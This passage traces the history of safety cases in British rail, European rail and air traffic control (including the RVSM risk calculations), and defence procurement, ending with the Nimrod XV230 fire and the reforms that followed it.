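The government changed the system before Cullen had finished his inquiry. The *Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000* took effect on 31 December 2000 and made HSE responsible for accepting the train operators' safety cases as well as Railtrack's. Maxwell recalls in *Ladbroke Grove 25 years* that Railtrack's safety and standards department became a separate organisation, Railway Safety, and later the Rail Safety and Standards Board.

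By then a broken rail had derailed a train at Hatfield in October 2000, killing four people. Railtrack knew the rail was cracked and had a replacement ready beside the track. As with SN109, Railtrack controlled the source of the danger under a safety case that HSE had accepted. Contractors maintained the track, which added another organisational boundary to the one between track and trains.

Cullen's second report, on safety management and regulation, came out on 20 September 2001. He thought railway companies should continue to write safety cases and that HSE should accept them directly. He also recommended an independent body to investigate accidents, which would not have to judge its own past decisions as a regulator might. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) began work in 2005.

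Cullen's remit did not cover whether the railway should be publicly or privately owned, but he could consider how privatisation had affected safety. Thompsons, a law firm that represents trade unions, considered his chapter on management and culture the most important in the report. Better safety cases could not by themselves make managers act on a warning about a signal. Two weeks after the report came out, Railtrack went into administration, largely because of the cost of repairs and disruption after Hatfield. Network Rail, a company without shareholders, took over the track in 2002. The change removed investors from the original conflict of interest, but by then HSE had already taken over the decisions in which that conflict mattered.

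### From safety cases to certificates

In 2004 the European Union adopted a railway safety directive, partly to make it easier for companies to run trains in more than one country. Until then, an operator might have to deal with different safety authorities and documents in each country. Under the directive, an operator applied for a certificate in two parts. The first part confirmed that the operator had an adequate safety management system, and other member states had to recognise it. The second covered the requirements of a particular national network. If Britain had continued to require a complete safety case as well, it would have undermined the purpose of the first part.

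Britain implemented the directive through the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006, which replaced safety cases with certificates for train operators and authorisations for the companies that manage track. Both normally last for up to five years. The Office of Rail Regulation (ORR) described the regulations as a good opportunity to consolidate the existing rules.

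At the same time, on 1 April 2006, responsibility for rail safety moved from HSE to ORR, which already regulated Network Rail's finances. Cullen had wanted it to stay with HSE. A regulator that sets Network Rail's budget can make sure it covers the cost of safety, but also has to press Network Rail to spend less. Unlike Railtrack, ORR does not earn money from train traffic, so its conflict of interest is weaker, though it is similar to the one that led Cullen to move offshore safety away from the Department of Energy.

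The change from safety cases to certificates was smaller than it sounds. Companies still need permission to run trains or manage track. They must assess their risks, run a safety management system and cooperate with one another. They must also still reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, because that duty comes from the 1974 Act. The old safety cases consisted largely of descriptions of policies and procedures, and such descriptions make up much of what applicants now give ORR.

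Britain no longer requires each company to bring its risk assessment and precautions together in one document and have a regulator accept it. An applicant for a certificate has to show that it has a sound system for finding and controlling risks, but it does not have to submit a complete argument that the system has worked for its own trains and routes. ORR therefore depends more on later inspections to check this. Engineers still write safety cases for individual projects such as new signalling, where European standards call for them.

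Staff have repeated old mistakes under the new system. At Cardiff in December 2016, a passenger train nearly ran onto points that a resignalling team had failed to secure, after staff had again worked too many hours. At Waterloo in August 2017, a train hit a stationary engineering train because testers had left a temporary wire in the signalling. RAIB's *Collision at London Waterloo, 15 August 2017* (2018) compares the accident with Clapham, whose inquiry had led to major changes in how engineers tested signalling. These incidents do not show that safety cases would have worked better, since bad practice on site also went unnoticed when companies had to write them. Fatal train accidents have become rarer since the 1980s.

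### Great British Railways

Since leaving the European Union, Britain has been free to bring railway safety cases back, but has kept the 2006 regulations. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to put the track and most passenger trains under a single public body, Great British Railways. ORR would remain the safety regulator, and the new body would presumably need both an authorisation for its track and a certificate for its trains.

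The reorganisation would remove many of the boundaries that made safety cases necessary in 1994. Great British Railways would know both how well its trains brake and where the signals are, although British Rail had the same advantage when the Clapham crash happened. Freight companies and some independent passenger operators would still run on its track, so the duty to cooperate would still matter. Great British Railways would also decide when these companies could use the track, including where they compete with its own trains. This would create a new conflict of interest, but ORR would still issue the companies' safety certificates, so the cascade would not return.

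## What must be shown when a European railway or air traffic system changes?

European law on railways and air traffic control mostly requires a safety argument about a change, such as new signalling or a new rule on how far apart aircraft must fly, whereas an offshore operator has to justify its whole platform. Limiting the argument to the change saves work because engineers can treat the existing system as the starting point. But a signal that has been dangerous for years, like SN109 at Ladbroke Grove, needs no new argument until someone alters it, so companies have to find such dangers through their ordinary safety management.

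### Is the change significant?

The rail rules, known as the common safety method for risk assessment, are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). Britain kept them after leaving the European Union. The company proposing a change, usually a train operator, a track company or a manufacturer, first decides whether it affects safety at all. If it does, the company judges whether the change is significant by considering

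- how bad the consequences of a failure could credibly be;
- how new the change is to the industry or to the company;
- how complex it is;
- whether anyone could monitor it afterwards and step in;
- whether the company could go back to the old system;
- what it adds up to when combined with other recent changes.

The last criterion makes it harder to avoid scrutiny by splitting a large change into small ones.

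Suppose a track company wants to replace the relay interlocking at a busy junction with a computer. An interlocking stops signallers from setting conflicting routes for two trains. The change is clearly significant because a failure could cause a collision, the company has never used a computer for this job, and it will scrap the relays afterwards.

The company making the change decides whether an independent assessor will examine its work, and it has a financial reason to decide against it. If it does decide against it, the company only has to record its reasons and follow its own safety procedures. National safety authorities supervise these decisions, but they might not review a particular one until after the change.

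### Three ways to accept a risk

The company next describes the interlocking's functions, its connections to other equipment, its operating conditions, and any assumptions. A competent team lists every reasonably foreseeable hazard in a hazard record, which the company maintains once the equipment is in use. The team need not further analyse hazards whose risk is broadly acceptable, but it has to justify leaving them out and check that together they contribute only a limited share of the total risk.

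For each remaining hazard, the company can choose among three methods.

| Method | What the company must show | Example at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | It follows rules that the rail industry widely recognises and that cover the hazard | Lightning damages the equipment |
| Reference system | A similar system has proved acceptably safe in similar conditions | A signaller misreads a screen that other junctions already use |
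| Explicit risk estimation | The estimated risk meets criteria based on European or national law | The computer wrongly turns a signal green |

If a recognised code covers a hazard, the company can accept the risk without further analysis. A reference system must still qualify for approval today, so the company cannot copy an obsolete signal box just because nothing has gone wrong there.

### One dangerous failure in a billion hours

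A 2015 amendment set two design targets for electrical and electronic equipment. Companies can use them when they estimate a risk explicitly. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, engineers need not reduce the risk further once they have shown that the failure happens no more than once in a billion operating hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is once in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour).

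"Directly" means nothing else has to fail. If a separate system would prevent 99 in 100 of the resulting accidents, the interlocking could fail 100 times as often and give the same level of safety (10⁻⁷ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹).

A machine that just meets the looser target would fail dangerously about once in 1,100 years. But 1,000 such machines running continuously total 8.76 million hours a year, so one of them would fail dangerously nearly every year. At the stricter target, the same 1,000 machines would have one dangerous failure in about 114 years. The European Commission adopted the term "design targets" to distinguish accepting a piece of equipment from accepting the railway's overall risk.

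The targets also barely cover programming errors, which caused the same difficulty at Sizewell B. The regulation requires companies to control such errors through safety and quality processes that suit the target. A company can therefore meet the 10⁻⁹ target without measuring how often its software fails. The nuclear inspectors also relied heavily on process, but they accepted a much less demanding figure for the computers.

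### The company's own assessor

An independent assessment body must examine every significant change. The company making the change normally appoints the body, which can be part of the same company if it is independent, competent, and accredited or officially recognised. The assessor studies the change, checks the company's safety and quality processes and how staff applied them, and writes a report. The company may disagree with the findings if it records why. The company then signs a declaration that it has controlled all the identified risks to an acceptable level.

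When a new vehicle or signalling system needs authorisation, the national safety authority must accept this declaration. The authority may ask for more analysis only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. An assessor in another country must not reopen the report if the system will work under the same conditions and equivalent criteria apply.

These limits spare manufacturers from proving the same thing in every country. They also mean that one assessor's mistake can be accepted across Europe along with the product, and that a regulator with a well-founded suspicion but no proof can do little. Offshore, by contrast, the operator has to satisfy HSE. The assessor also depends on the company for work, though it could lose its accreditation if its standards slipped.

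### What goes into a signalling safety case

The European standard EN 50129, published in 2003 and revised in 2018, covers electronic signalling equipment. It divides a safety case into six parts:

- a definition of the system;
- evidence of quality management;
- evidence of safety management, including the hazard record;
- a technical safety report;
- references to other safety cases on which this one depends;
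- a conclusion.

The technical report is the core of the safety case. It explains how the system works normally, what happens when a component fails, and whether heat or electrical interference could make it unsafe. It also gives test results and lists application conditions, which users must meet for the argument to hold, such as replacing a part every five years.

Suppliers can reuse much of this work. The maker of the interlocking writes a generic product case for the computer itself. A generic application case shows that the computer can safely apply, for example, British signalling rules. A specific application case covers the junction, including its track layout and installation. The engineers who write it can rely on the two generic cases, but they must show they have met the application conditions.

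The site work still needs careful checking, because a generic safety case cannot reveal installation faults such as the loose wire at Clapham. A supplier can also pass an unsolved design problem to the railway as one more condition for its staff to remember.

### An accident target for air traffic control

EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe, adopted its own rules on changes, known as ESARR 4, in April 2001. The rules, *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), required air traffic control providers to assess any change to their staff's tasks, procedures or equipment, from planning to decommissioning. Purely organisational changes came under separate rules. Providers had to document "correct and complete arguments" that the system was tolerably safe and would remain so.

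Air traffic management was to contribute directly to no more than 1.55 accidents to commercial aircraft per 100 million flight hours (1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per hour). EUROCONTROL also gave this limit as 2.31 × 10⁻⁸ per flight. CANSO, the air traffic control industry's trade body, reported over 9.5 million flights in 29 European countries in 2024 (*New EU report highlights need for greater investment*). At that level of traffic, the target would allow about 0.22 accidents a year (9.5 million × 2.31 × 10⁻⁸), or one every four and a half years. Providers were also expected to make the system safer than this whenever reasonable.

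ESARR 4 sorted the effects of hazards into five classes of severity, from accidents down to events with no immediate effect on safety. It set a numerical target only for accidents, because EUROCONTROL did not have enough data on the other classes. That was unfortunate, because near misses are much more common than accidents, and counting them would have shown much sooner whether a provider was meeting its targets.

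### Halving the distance between aircraft

EUROCONTROL's best-known safety case was for a change to all of Europe's upper airspace, called the reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM). Controllers had kept aircraft above 29,000 feet at least 2,000 feet apart vertically because the altimeters of the 1960s were inaccurate at that height. On 24 January 2002, European states reduced the minimum to 1,000 feet between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, which created six new flight levels. FlightGlobal's Emma Kelly reported that the change should increase capacity by 20 per cent in some areas. According to Doyle, it affected 60 control centres and more than 8,000 aircraft, many of which needed better altimeters.

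Fowler (2008), in *The Generic Safety Argument*, sets out a simplified version of the case. The main claim is that RVSM is acceptably safe, meaning that the risk of an accident meets the target, is no higher than before, and is as low as reasonably practicable. Four claims support it:

- the specification is safe;
- everyone has implemented it correctly;
- the switchover will be safe;
- monitoring will continue to demonstrate safety afterwards.

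The evidence for the specification included measurements of how accurately aircraft kept their height, about four years of RVSM over the North Atlantic, and five years of simulations in 11 areas. The simulations revealed problems at the borders with airspace that still used the old separation. Pilots also worried about turbulence from aircraft only 1,000 feet above them. Aviation Today (2002) records that a scheme collected 24 reports of such turbulence in about a year before the change.

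Fowler stresses that engineers also had to examine what happens when nothing fails. If 1,000 feet of vertical separation were too little for aircraft with working altimeters and careful crews, RVSM would be unsafe even with perfectly reliable equipment.

### From a collision target to limits on hazards

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, set the target for the vertical risk at 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour. Inaccurate height-keeping by the aircraft's own equipment could account for at most half of this. A collision counts as two accidents because it destroys two aircraft, so the overall target allows one collision per 400 million flight hours.

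Two aircraft collide only if they overlap horizontally and vertically at the same time. Analysts estimated how often aircraft pass directly above or below one another, and combined this with the chance that height errors eliminate the 1,000 feet between them. Errors that large are so rare that the result depends heavily on how analysts extrapolate from smaller ones.

Mistakes by pilots and controllers need a different calculation. For RVSM airspace, EUROCONTROL's *Example of TLS Apportionment Method* allots 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ collisions per flight hour to vertical separation and leaves the rest of the ESARR 4 figure for horizontal separation. It then divides the vertical allowance equally among seven hazards.

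One hazard is that the system for separating aircraft vertically stops working. The analysts assume that horizontal separation then fails one time in five, and that another aircraft is directly above or below one time in 1,000. The hazard therefore leads to a collision 2 times in 10,000 (0.2 × 0.001), and it may happen at most

2.5 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ (7 × 0.0002) = 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ times per flight hour.

Another hazard is that the controller's screen wrongly shows an aircraft as approved for RVSM. The estimated chance of a collision is about 1 in a million, which gives a limit of 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. Nearly 90 per cent of that chance comes from cases where the crew notices the error. The controller then has to move the aircraft, and the analysts assume, without giving data, that the extra work leads to a collision one time in a million. If the true figure were 1 in 100,000, the limit would be about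 nine times stricter.

The calculation is still useful because it shows which guess matters most. But under a sensible rule in the rail regulation, minor changes in assumptions should not produce significantly different requirements, and a limit that depends on an unsupported guess can easily break that rule.

### What monitoring found

Ground stations continued to measure aircraft heights after the switchover, and states reported cases where aircraft left their assigned level. *The EUR RVSM Safety Monitoring Report 2004* (Izquierdo, 2004) compared the results with the targets.

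| Source of risk | Target, fatal accidents per flight hour | Estimate for 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Height-keeping equipment | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.03 × 10⁻⁹ |
| All vertical risk | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.81 to 1.97 × 10⁻⁹ |

The risk from equipment was about 85 times below its target and made up less than 4 per cent of the total. The rest came from human and other operational errors. The evidence on those errors was much weaker, because it came from a four-month reporting campaign and some states still reported too few incidents. The highest estimate of the total risk was more than three times the previous year's, partly because more states had taken part. Estimates from earlier years may therefore have been low only because fewer people were reporting.

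Izquierdo concluded that reduced vertical separation minima (RVSM) could be considered tolerably safe, but that the data could not show with adequate confidence that RVSM met the overall target or had left the total risk of collision unchanged. The second conclusion is more important because, when a safety case includes a commitment to keep demonstrating safety, the reporting system must provide data good enough to do so.

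### The equipment left out of the calculation

Most large aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, which tells the pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. The RVSM safety case left this system out of its risk calculation, on the grounds that the system only reduces risk and omitting it would make the estimate pessimistic.

On 1 July 2002 two aircraft collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing 71 people. Both crews had descended, one following its collision avoidance system and the other following the controller's instruction, although its own system was telling it to climb. The aircraft had been at the same level, so the new 1,000-foot rule did not cause the collision. But the accident showed that the collision avoidance system could be part of a dangerous situation.

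In *Technical Note RVS-RR-02-03*, Ladkin (2002) used this and two earlier incidents to criticise the safety case. If the system makes some situations worse, analysts have to estimate the risk in each kind of situation, weight it by how often that situation arises, and add up the results. EUROCONTROL staff told Ladkin that a separate project had done this calculation. Ladkin read the project's reports and found simulations based on a couple of days of radar data, but did not find the calculation.

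The objection is sound but, as Ladkin acknowledged, it does not show that RVSM missed its target. The system may well prevent many more collisions than it causes. EUROCONTROL still needed to show this, because nearly all the aircraft covered by its safety case carried the system.

### Regulation 2017/373

The EU wrote ESARR 4's requirements into its own law, then replaced them in January 2020 with Regulation 2017/373. An air traffic control provider still has to support each change with a complete, documented and valid argument, but the regulation contains no common accident figure. The provider sets its own safety criteria, which must normally ensure that the system will be at least as safe after the change as before. If safety will get worse, the provider has to justify this, for example by showing that the reduction is temporary and later improvements will make up for it.

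A company that only supplies radar data cannot know how a fault would affect the risk of a collision, since that depends on what controllers do with the data. It therefore has to show only that its service will behave as specified. The air traffic control provider uses that evidence in its own safety argument.

Air traffic service providers notify the national aviation authority of planned changes. The authority chooses which to review based on how serious the consequences could be and how complex or unfamiliar the argument is. A change under review cannot go into service until the authority approves it. The aviation authority therefore has more say than its railway counterpart, which usually has to accept the company's declaration.

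Comparing a new system with the old one is often easier than proving an absolute accident rate, but the comparison works less well when the old system was never measured properly, as the RVSM reports show.

### Can anyone show that a failure is this rare?

Direct observation is not enough to demonstrate the lowest failure rates. If equipment runs for N hours without a dangerous failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3 ÷ N per hour. They need 30 million such hours to demonstrate the looser rail target, which 1,000 interlockings would accumulate in about three and a half years. The stricter target requires 3 billion hours, which would take the same interlockings more than 340 years.

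Air traffic has the same problem. In a follow-up note, *The RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case*, Ladkin estimated that EUROCONTROL would need 10 to 20 years of data to support its collision target statistically. That estimate is optimistic, because 400 million flight hours without a collision would give only about 63 per cent confidence that the true rate was no higher than one in 400 million. Reaching 95 per cent would take 1.2 billion collision-free hours, or 75 years at the 16 million hours a year implied by Ladkin's traffic figures.

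Engineers estimate the probability of a rare accident by multiplying larger probabilities that they can measure, such as the 1 in 1,000 chance that another aircraft is directly above or below. The result is right only if they have included every important hazard and allowed for failures with a common cause. At Überlingen, maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and part of the controller's warning system, and one controller was covering two workstations. Multiplying the separate probabilities of these weaknesses would have made the combination look far rarer than it was.

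A figure such as 10⁻⁹ is therefore useful for comparing designs, but it predicts the number of accidents poorly. Regulators still use such figures. *Risk evaluation*, a page from the EU's rail agency (ERA), lists the 2015 amendment, which introduced the rail design targets, as its most recently updated document on the common safety method. EUROCONTROL's 2024 guidelines for military and other state aircraft still provide for height monitoring in RVSM airspace, and ICAO material from 2026 applies the same technical target in the Middle East.

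Researchers are now considering halving the vertical separation between aircraft again, to 500 feet, using satellite-based height measurements. Boshuizen, Klein Obbink and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry*, found that this could in theory meet the technical target by a small margin. They also list unsolved problems, including collision avoidance systems and the jamming of satellite signals. Jamming could affect many aircraft at once, so a calculation that treated their height errors as independent could easily underestimate the risk by more than that margin.

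## What did British defence standards require, and what went wrong with Nimrod?

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) chooses and pays for the armed forces' equipment, so it could demand safety cases in its contracts without a new law. It did this through defence standards, first for software and later for whole systems. In the best-known failure of this approach, a Royal Air Force Nimrod whose safety case was about eighteen months old caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died.

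### Rules written into contracts

A defence standard binds a company only if a contract includes it, and the Ministry of Defence (MOD) can drop clauses that do not apply, according to its *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). Defence standards are not law, but the MOD and its suppliers both have legal duties under the 1974 Act. Only the suppliers can be prosecuted, because the MOD is part of the Crown.

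The contract also sets which dangers a supplier has to analyse. A company that designs an engine may have to analyse the dangers of the design, but not how crews will use it or mechanics will maintain it. Someone at the MOD has to combine the suppliers' analyses and enforce the standard, although rejecting a weak safety case may delay the MOD's own project and add to its cost. Railtrack had a similar conflict of interest when it judged the safety cases of the train operators that paid it.

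The MOD normally preferred international standards to its own, but a defence minister told MPs in April 1989 that there was no adequate international standard for safety-related software (Hansard). Bloomfield and Bishop write in *Safety and Assurance Cases* (2010) that the MOD had also found defects in systems already in use. The MOD was also losing scientific staff, which gave it more reason to make suppliers produce the evidence.

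### The interim standards of 1991

The Ministry of Defence issued two interim standards on 5 April 1991. The first, 00-55, *The Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment*, made formal methods compulsory (Bradley, 1993, *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*). Programmers who use formal methods write the specification in mathematical notation and then prove that the program meets it.

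Proof is attractive because nobody can test every situation. A program that reads three sensors, each with 65,536 possible values, can receive about 280 trillion combinations. Testing them all at a million a second would take about nine years. A proof can cover every combination at once but, as at Sizewell B, it does not show that the specification is right.

The second standard, 00-56, covered hazard analysis. The MOD needed it partly because people were trying to classify systems as not safety-critical, which would have exempted those systems from 00-55. *Safety Management* (Geary, 1991), an MOD engineer's account of the new standard, points out that software is dangerous only as part of a larger system. Engineers therefore had to start with the accidents the whole system could cause and work down to the components that could contribute to them. They recorded each hazard, and what they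 did about it, in a hazard log.

The standard sorted accidents into risk classes by severity and likelihood. In the 1996 edition, an accident that could kill several people was in class A, which meant intolerable, if its likelihood was rated "occasional". If it was rated "improbable", two steps down the scale, it was in class C, and a project's safety committee could accept it. An optimistic guess about likelihood could therefore make an intolerable risk acceptable without any change to the equipment.

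Geary also describes a problem that civilian standards mostly avoid. A railway signal can fail safely by turning red, but a gun that protects a ship from missiles may endanger everyone on board if it stops working. The revised draft therefore let engineers weigh the hazards of a weapon against the greater danger of an enemy attack.

### Industry's objections

*The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* describes the release of the first drafts in 1989 as controversial, and most of the argument was about formal methods. Few programmers had the mathematical training these required, and companies had little experience of what the work would cost. According to Hansard, ministers had left open how much of it would be compulsory before the drafts appeared. One MP also asked whether companies would have to follow both 00-55 and a planned international standard.

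The comments on 00-56 were strong enough that the Department of Trade and Industry traced each one through to the final text. Geary replied that trials on live projects had contradicted some of the complaints about the standard's style, but accepted that the first draft had oversimplified the classification of risks. The trials also supported the complaint that safety assessors found it hard to quote a fixed price, because the amount of work depended on the system and how well its designers had documented it. The MOD's projects often avoided this problem by ordering the work in smaller fixed-price packages.

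Geary's main argument for the expense was that a design change after production typically cost 100 times as much as one made during specification and design. That is a good reason to start safety analysis early, but it does not show that formal proof was worth its price.

### From proof to argument

According to Bloomfield and Bishop, the first standard to require a safety case specifically for software was the full version of 00-55, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997). Suppliers could now combine proof with testing and other evidence, which gave them some of the flexibility they had asked for. Proof still carried more weight than statistical evidence, and evidence about the program itself carried more weight than evidence about how it was developed.

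Much of this thinking came from the nuclear industry. Bloomfield, Bishop and a colleague were involved with Sizewell B's computerised protection system at the time of the public inquiry. Their consultancy, Adelard, later drafted the safety case requirements in the defence standards. Adelard also sells software for writing safety cases, so it gained from their adoption.

In December 2004 the MOD replaced 00-56 with a goal-based version that also took over the subject of 00-55. Adelard's 1998 manual had defined a safety case as a body of evidence that provides an argument. The new 00-56 defined it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". This put the argument first, which Tim Kelly had found writers were neglecting.

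The new standard required more judgement from suppliers and the MOD. Suppliers had to work out what would convince the MOD, and the MOD needed people who could recognise a bad argument. *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton, 2005) discusses the challenges for both.

This did not work well for software. The MOD declared 00-55 obsolete in April 2005, expecting the new 00-56 to guide software suppliers. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014) reports that several attempts to provide that guidance failed, and that the obsolete standard remained one of the most frequently downloaded. The MOD reissued 00-55 in 2014 and widened its scope to cover complex electronics as well as software.

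| Date | 00-55 (software) | 00-56 (whole systems) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Interim standard | Interim standard |
| 1996–97 | Full standard, with a software safety case | Full standard |
| 2004–05 | Declared obsolete | Goal-based revision |
| 2014 | Reissued for "programmable elements" | Still in force |
| Latest issue | July 2021 | October 2023 |

The 2023 edition of 00-56, which the MOD now writes as 00-056, changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall" to avoid "commercial ambiguity". A contract has to make clear what a company has promised to deliver, and a general goal is harder to price and enforce than a list of tasks. Suppliers may still use other standards if they produce equivalent evidence.

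### How XV230 caught fire

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. XV230, which in 1969 became the first to enter RAF service, caught fire within minutes of refuelling in mid-air.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Most of the wreckage had disappeared, but photographs and recording equipment survived. Haddon-Cave thought fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank through a relief valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage, seeped in through joints and reached a bay containing a hot-air duct at about 400 degrees. He considered a leaking fuel coupling the second most likely source.

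The danger had built up over twenty years. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, connected it to an extra air-conditioning unit in about 1979, and added permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling in about 1989. If the overflow theory is right, every part may have worked as designed on the day of the fire, so an analysis that looked only for broken components could have missed the danger. For the same reason, the engineers who halved the distance between aircraft had to consider what could go wrong even if every part worked.

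### How the safety case was written and signed off

Military regulations made safety cases compulsory for aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built and modified the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases. The MOD's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

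BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "open", meaning it had not finished dealing with them, and about 30 per cent "unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire involving the hot-air duct, was in both groups. The review's executive summary, reproduced as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that BAE deliberately kept the scale of these gaps from its customer at handover meetings in 2004. The customer could have found the gaps by reading the reports carefully, but it had put a fairly junior person in charge of the work. QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

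In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists some of the mistakes.

| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
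|---|---|
| Equipment would detect and put out a fire in the bay | The bay had no such equipment |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler | Some parts were bare, and some of the insulation was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 operational aircraft had about one such leak a fortnight |

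A fleet that flew, say, 10,000 hours a year would have one leak a century at the rate in the last row. The comparison is rough, because if the rate is for a single coupling, it must be multiplied by the number of couplings on the aircraft. But the MOD had the leak records, and any mechanic could have questioned the estimate. Almost nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's main base, knew the safety case existed.

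Haddon-Cave blamed these errors on a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A long record is useful evidence only if the aircraft is in the same condition and doing the same job. For most of those years the Nimrod was newer, and for about the first twenty it had no permanent refuelling equipment. There had also been a recent warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod while the safety case was still unfinished.

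### Would a better safety case have saved the aircraft?

Haddon-Cave had no doubt that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. He was probably right, though someone would also have had to act on the hazard it identified, at a time when the MOD's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years. A full redesign might have been hard to justify for an aircraft close to retirement, but the MOD could still have stopped using the duct in flight or suspended refuelling.

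Air Commodore George Baber, who led the project team, told the inquest that his team had made a mistake in assessing the hazard. According to a BBC report copied in *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, he said the Nimrod would not have been passed as safe to fly if they had known then what they knew by 2008.

The companies said much less when the review came out. BAE replied that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", while QinetiQ wanted time to study the report and promised to learn from it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The source of the fuel was in doubt, as BAE suggested, but Haddon-Cave was certain that the duct had ignited it, and BAE had left the hazard involving that duct open and unclassified.

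### "Paper safety"

Haddon-Cave also listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general. Many were too long and obscure, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Fingleton made almost the same complaint about nuclear safety cases sixteen years later. For the military cases, consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long reports, partly to justify their invoices. When the aircraft was old, they often dug out decades-old design documents instead of examining its present condition. Auditors then checked whether the writers had followed the process, and paid less attention to whether the argument was right.

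The most serious criticism was that safety case authors set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be. Looking for those reasons was awkward for BAE on Nimrod, because its own predecessors had produced the designs.

Few of these complaints were new. Witnesses at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry had told Lord Cullen that railway auditors chased paper trails, and a senior railway inspector had called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". In 2008 Tim Kelly had described the "apologetic safety case", which engineers write after the design is finished, when they can only excuse its faults. Kelly also warned that colourful diagrams could make a weak argument look convincing. Haddon-Cave had seen yards-long diagrams in goal structuring notation, a way of drawing safety arguments that Kelly helped to develop.

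Even so, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and in 2017 still called them "invaluable". The review recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming that a system was safe. It said they should be short and easy to understand, and that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft should have a major part in writing them. It also said that the regulator or the armed services, not industry, should draw them up.

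### The reforms

The government accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). The main result was the Military Aviation Authority, set up in 2010 to regulate military flying separately from the people who buy and operate the aircraft. It replaced a confusing collection of rulebooks with a single set of regulations (Military Aviation Authority, *5 years on from Haddon-Cave*, 2014). It later became part of the Defence Safety Authority, which also covers ships, land equipment and other defence activities.

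Named individuals, called duty holders, are now personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft under their command. This deals with one of the main problems on Nimrod, where BAE, the project team and QinetiQ could each assume that another had done the checking.

The MOD did not adopt the new name, and suppliers still write safety cases under 00-056. The regulator does not write the overall case for an aircraft either. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own that document, but it would then have had to judge its own argument. The MOD's arrangement is better on this point, provided the duty holder understands the case and does not simply accept what the supplier delivers.

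The current 00-056 also requires suppliers to do engineering work that can find "counter-evidence", signs that a system may not meet its safety requirements. Incidents in service count as counter-evidence, so under the current standard an event like the duct rupture of November 2004 should make engineers re-examine the safety argument. Outside defence, the nuclear regulator added an appendix on the Nimrod failings to its guide for inspectors.

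### Did practice improve?

In September 2010, MOD inspectors checking BAE's safety case for the MRA4, the Nimrod's intended successor, found a hot-air pipe close to an uninsulated fuel line, according to a press report copied in *Nimrods had ‘critical fault’*. This was an early encouraging sign, because the inspectors had compared the safety case with the aircraft itself, which nobody had done properly for the older Nimrod. But the discovery also suggests that BAE's designers had not fully learned the lesson of XV230. The government cancelled the MRA4 the following month in a wider defence review.

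The second Nimrod safety case, which replaced the flawed original, cost more than £3 million in consultancy fees, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. That was over seven times the cost of the original, which Haddon-Cave had criticised as poor value.

The best evidence of what happened later comes from the Military Aviation Authority's own audits. They found that people still did not understand how to develop and use a sound safety case, especially when buying new aircraft. Too often the safety case was a store of evidence with nothing to connect it to the claim that the aircraft was safe. The equipment teams still did much of the work, although the people who operate an aircraft carry its risks.

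The authority commissioned a study, which reported in October 2016, seven years after the Nimrod review. The study recommended that safety cases start from an argument and cover training, people and maintenance as well as equipment. It also recommended that the regulator endorse them at key stages of a project. The authority accepted the recommendations and proposed a revised regulation and a new manual in January 2019.

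According to the manual, the military cannot simply copy the airlines. In civil aviation the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each make a separate safety argument, which works because airlines fly in stable, well-understood conditions. A military aircraft may get a new task or theatre of war at short notice, so someone has to check that the separate arguments still fit together. When the MOD leaves this check until an aircraft is in service, it often has to restrict how the forces can use the aircraft.

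## How was the idea adapted for merchant ships and medical devices?

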